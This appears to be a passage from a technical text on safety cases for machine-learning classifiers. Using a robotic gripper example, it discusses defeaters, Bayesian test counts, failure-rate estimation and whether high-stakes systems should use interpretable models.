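A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Dstl at the consultancy Adelard, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe that the claim is false. For example, a thin casting may crack if the gripper squeezes harder, which contradicts A2. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the list of sensors for T2 dates from before the last retraining, T2 may still be true, but the evidence is about a different model.

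The table applies five likely defeaters to the gripper.

| Defeater | In the gripper case | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The team claims a property of the family for the whole signal chain | Software divides each reading by the average of all eight, so one faulty sensor changes every input to the forest | Simulate a fault at each sensor and count how many inputs change |
| The certificate uses the wrong norm | T2 covers any change to one reading (L0), but heat makes all eight sensors drift slightly | Match every disturbance in the hazard analysis to a claim that covers it |
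| An assumption of the error bound fails in use | The factory starts to use oily castings from a new supplier | Compare readings from the factory with the test data, and test on suppliers left out of training |
| The team uses a variant that lacks the property | A standard random forest chooses sensors afresh at every split, so one tree may use all eight | List the sensors that each tree in the deployed model uses |
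| The surrounding software is faulty | The controller loads an old or damaged copy of the forest | Compare the scores of the deployed and tested versions on the same readings |

The fourth defeater is easy to miss because both versions are random forests and may have the same test accuracy. If the team switched to boosted trees, which add up their scores instead of averaging them, the limit of 0.25 would also no longer hold.

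Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues give a real example of the fifth in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019). They analysed the source code of the object detector YOLO and found faults that no proof about the network would reveal: memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load incorrect but plausible weights.

They also criticise robustness certificates for individual inputs, because the size of the certified region is arbitrary, nobody can list all future inputs, and an attacker can simply cover a stop sign. These are fair objections to T5, which concerns chosen grips, but they are weaker against T2, which holds for every input and describes a fault that real sensors have.

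The Adelard templates list defeaters for a learned sensor, including an unsuitable algorithm, insufficient stability and too little diversity in an ensemble. They suggest addressing instability by injecting noise in tests and using ensembles. An ensemble alone is weak protection, since Chandra and colleagues found sudden swings in almost every tree ensemble they searched. T3 rules out such swings in the gripper's forest for the four force readings but not for the other four.

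### Which doubts more testing can remove

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines where doubt enters an argument of this kind. The claim is that the technique is "inherently sufficient" to fulfil the safety requirements, and Burton and Herd accept analysis, experiments and well-documented benchmarks for similar tasks as support. An assessor should ask separately whether the stated context is right, whether the evidence is sound and whether the conclusion follows from it.

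They then sort the remaining uncertainty into four levels taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The right-hand column applies the levels to the gripper.

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Question for the gripper team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | How much do readings vary between identical grips? |
| 2 | Limited statistical confidence | How precisely do the tests measure the failure rate? |
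| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Do the tests include oily castings and worn pads? |
| 4 | Missing knowledge of how things are related | Do these eight sensors reveal every way a grip can be loose? |

Repeating the same tests helps only at the second level. A team might measure robustness with a narrow confidence interval but still be unable to show that the chosen inputs represent real use. A readable model can help at the fourth level, because specialists can compare it with what they know about grippers.

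Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible even when the environment and task are uncertain, if engineers understand the system well, and also for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task. They consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. For pedestrian detection, where the task is unclear, they suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, as one remedy.

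### What the argument is worth in tests

The assessor needs to know how many tests a good argument can replace. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to answer this in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. Evidence from development gives the assessor some initial confidence in a low failure rate, and failure-free tests or operation then increase that confidence. The Adelard templates recommend the same approach for combining the two kinds of evidence.

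Before the tests, the assessor states only one belief, that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the rate is at most T. This distribution places probability θ exactly at ε, because a lower failure rate would make passing the tests more likely and so increase confidence in the claim. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above T, where an unacceptable classifier has the best chance of passing.

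A classifier at ε passes n independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and one just above T with probability of almost (1 − T)ⁿ. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) expresses the confidence after the tests as a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the rate is acceptable and all tests pass, and the denominator is the probability that all tests pass. In the worst case, this is

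confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − T)ⁿ]

To reach a confidence of c, the team needs

n ≥ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − T)]

For the gripper, T is 1 in 10,000 and c is 0.95. The table gives the number of failure-free tests for an ε of 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 57,100 |
| 0.5 | about 32,700 |
| 0.9 | about 8,300 |
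| 0.95 | none |

The ordinary held-out test needs about 30,000 cases and no prior belief, so a prior of 0.5 saves no tests. The two methods need the same number of tests at a prior of about 0.56, so the argument from the technique saves tests only if it makes the assessor more confident than that. In the ordinary calculation, 95% means that a classifier just above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, whereas in the Bayesian one it is the assessor's probability that this classifier meets the target.

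With a prior of 0.9, the argument saves more than 21,000 tests, but this saving is sensitive to defeaters. If there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind the argument is false, and the argument provides no support in that case, the prior drops to 0.81 and the team needs about 16,600 tests, twice as many as with a prior of 0.9.

The belief also has to be about a rate well below the target. With a prior of 0.9 that the rate is at most 1 in 20,000, the team needs about 14,900 tests. If ε equals T, no number of tests is enough, because in the worst case the classifier's rate is either exactly at the limit or just above it, and tests cannot distinguish the two.

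A single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the worst case is now that all of the favourable probability was on a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. More successes could then help only if the assessor added a further belief, such as how likely the rate is to be below 1 in a million.

This is one example of a general point made by Salako and Muhammad (2025) in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They prove that the worst case consists of a few isolated failure rates, and stress that what counts as conservative depends on the observations and the claim. Suppose the gripper team has a prior of 0.9 and 8,300 successes, and wants to know the chance of passing the next 1,000 tests. The worst case for this claim puts the doubtful 10% at a failure rate of about 1 in 7,800 instead of just above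 1 in 10,000, and the guaranteed chance of passing is 98.6%. A team therefore cannot reuse one worst-case distribution for every claim.

The calculation also assumes that tests are independent and conditions of use don't change. Zhao and colleagues expected dependence between tests to matter little when failures are rare, though they asked for more research. According to Salako and Muhammad, later work found that even small departures from independence have a significant impact. Dependence matters because failures can cluster. If each failure has a 50% chance of causing another on the next grip, failures come in runs of two on average. The same failure rate then produces half as many runs, so the team needs about twice as many tests to have the same chance of seeing a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference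 to this problem.

### What could justify the prior

A prior of 0.5 is a strong claim, though it may look neutral. It gives even odds that the classifier is ten times better than the target. An assessor who considered every power of ten between 1 in 1 and 1 in a million equally likely would have a prior of one in six and would need about 50,600 tests.

Zhao and colleagues suggest building the prior from the three sources of a classifier's error. Estimation error arises when training does not find the best model in the family. Approximation error arises when even that model falls short of the best possible classifier. Bayes error remains for any classifier, because some inputs do not determine the right answer. Good development can reduce the first two, and Zhao and colleagues compare the aim of eliminating them to that of writing conventional software without faults.

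The argument for the restricted forest contributes little to such a prior. T6 shows only that the restriction adds little to the approximation error, and T2 concerns broken sensors, which may cause few of the failures. The Bayes error could be decisive, because if 1 in 50,000 loose grips produces exactly the same readings as ordinary secure grips, no technique can reach 1 in 100,000 without rejecting those secure grips too. Generalisation bounds do not help either, since the tyre-noise example would need 100 times its 8.5 million recordings to guarantee 1 in 100,000.

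A track record could justify a high prior. Under Laplace's rule of succession, eight successes in eight comparable projects give a probability of 9/10 for the next one. But confirming a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free cases for each project, or 2.4 million in total. A manufacturer with thousands of similar grippers in use might have such records, but a team using the technique for the first time does not. An assessor should reject a prior of 0.9 that rests only on the properties of the technique.

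Zhao and colleagues describe a more gradual route, in which the operator first uses the system under restrictions that limit the harm it can do, then relaxes them as failure-free operation raises confidence. For example, the gripper could start in an area where nobody walks below the arm.

### Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

A later paper by several of the same researchers offers a way to turn robustness results into an estimate of the failure rate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of inputs into small cells and calculate

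λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. Suppose 95% of loose grips fall in cells with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and the other 5% fall in cells with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The overall rate is then about 6 in 100,000. With equal numbers of each type of cell, a plain average over cells would give about 50 in 100,000, because it would give the rare, difficult grips as much weight as the common ones.

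The first step is to choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. Dong and colleagues base the size on the smallest distance between examples of different classes. They then take a dataset that represents real use and estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Next, they sample random inputs within each cell and count the errors. Finally, they combine the results and their statistical uncertainty.

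Their worked example is a classifier for points in a square divided into 250 by 250 cells. The estimated failure rate is 0.49%, with an upper limit only slightly higher, but the ordinary test error is 1.8%. An assessor should not simply accept the lower figure, because in cells without labelled data the method treats the classifier's own most frequent label as the true one. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this approach fails where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more cells.

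The choice of cell size also assumes no Bayes error, meaning that different classes never produce the same input. The team has to find out whether this is true for the gripper.

Dong and colleagues applied the model to a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment and then docks by itself. They worked entirely in a simulator, using a YOLO network to recognise six kinds of object. They first identified what could go wrong in each part of the system. A wrong label from the network could lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance or a collision. They linked these events in a fault tree, which would let engineers calculate how reliable the network must be for a given risk of collision.

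Each camera image contains almost 200,000 numbers, too many to divide the space of possible images into cells. A second network was therefore trained to compress each image to eight numbers, and this smaller space was used to estimate how often different images occur. The recogniser was tested on slightly altered versions of a random sample of images. Training it on attacked images lowered its estimated failure rate. Weighting the estimate by how often images occur gave a result close to the plain average, because no kind of image was much more common than the others.

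The case demonstrates the procedure but does not show that the vehicle is safe. Dong and colleagues publish the estimates only as curves and have no agreed target to compare them with. They propose human divers and remote operators as the standard, but the necessary records of human performance are lacking.

In a second case, which used a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, training on attacked images made the network more robust but reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall. A safety case that reported the improved robustness without the loss of precision would therefore be misleading.

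### Should high-stakes uses be confined to interpretable techniques?

Burton and Herd write that if confidence in a model requires interpretability, the model should be interpretable by design. They cite a 2019 article in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The argument for interpretable models is that people who read them can recognise faults that the tests missed, as the oncologists did in the breast-cancer model from Chandra and colleagues.

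The opposing argument is that the alternative to an opaque model may be worse. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom are researchers at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, argue that engineers should compare the expected harm from a complex model with that from current practice, which also carries risk. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British regulatory principle that a company must reduce risk until further reductions would cost disproportionately more than they are worth.

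Their example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare an inspector who checks every image for £350, the network alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the images where the network reports a crack or incomplete penetration. They assume the inspector never makes a mistake, which favours manual inspection. If cracks are the only defects, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound.

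This threshold follows from two costs. By their figures, the hybrid saves about £300 on each sound weld but costs about £2,100 more on each cracked one, because the network sometimes reports no defect and the inspector never sees the image. The £2,100 is uncertain because the test included only 64 cracked welds. The network missed 2 of them, which is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of 9%. At that rate, the threshold would be about 93%. Anyone who objects to putting a monetary value on a ruptured pressure vessel will reject the method, but a company already makes that trade-off implicitly when it decides how many welds to inspect.

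The weld example is a good reason not to ban opaque techniques. The task is narrow, and engineers can collect test images and estimate the consequences of an error. Burton and Herd think an argument for an opaque network could succeed in this situation. Where nobody can specify the task fully or collect representative tests, being able to read the model is much more valuable, and a regulator would be right to require it. A rule based only on the stakes would not distinguish between these situations.

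A list of approved techniques would also enforce such a rule poorly. A single decision tree is readable, but nobody can follow a thousand deep trees that each use 64 features. The gripper's forest is readable only because it is restricted to pairs of sensors. If interpretability is part of the argument, the team should test it, for example by planting a fault in one of the maps and seeing whether the specialists find it.

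### Do properties of the technique deserve weight beside direct measurement?

A sceptic can argue that the failure rate already includes the effects of every property of the model. Robustness matters to safety only if it prevents errors, in which case the classifier will make fewer errors in representative tests. The Bayesian calculation gives this view some support. An argument that leaves the assessor at even odds saves no tests, and few teams could justify the prior of 0.9 that would save many.

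Representative tests, however, contain few rare events. Suppose a sensor breaks during 1 in 100,000 grips. A test of 30,000 grips has a 74% chance of containing no breakage. But a broken sensor stays broken until someone notices, so it can affect thousands of grips in a row. The team could simulate faults, but it could not try every wrong value with every possible grip. T2 covers all these combinations, as long as A1 holds and the grip scores at least 0.45 with correct readings.

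Properties of the technique also help to show that the team has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A record of why the team restricted the forest, and how much accuracy this lost, shows whether a safer design was available at little extra cost. A test result shows only whether the classifier meets the numerical target. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports a study, commissioned by Dstl, of which safety arguments developers can and cannot make for autonomous systems. The study considered the properties of learning techniques together with those of the wider system.

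The sceptic is right about the failure rate in normal use, for which an assessor should rely on direct measurement and give the technique little or no credit. For rare faults and for choosing between designs, a proved property can be better evidence than any practical test. In both cases, the team may count each piece of evidence only once. If the assessor adopted a prior of 0.9 because of 8,300 failure-free grips, the team cannot count the same grips as the 8,300 tests required under that prior.
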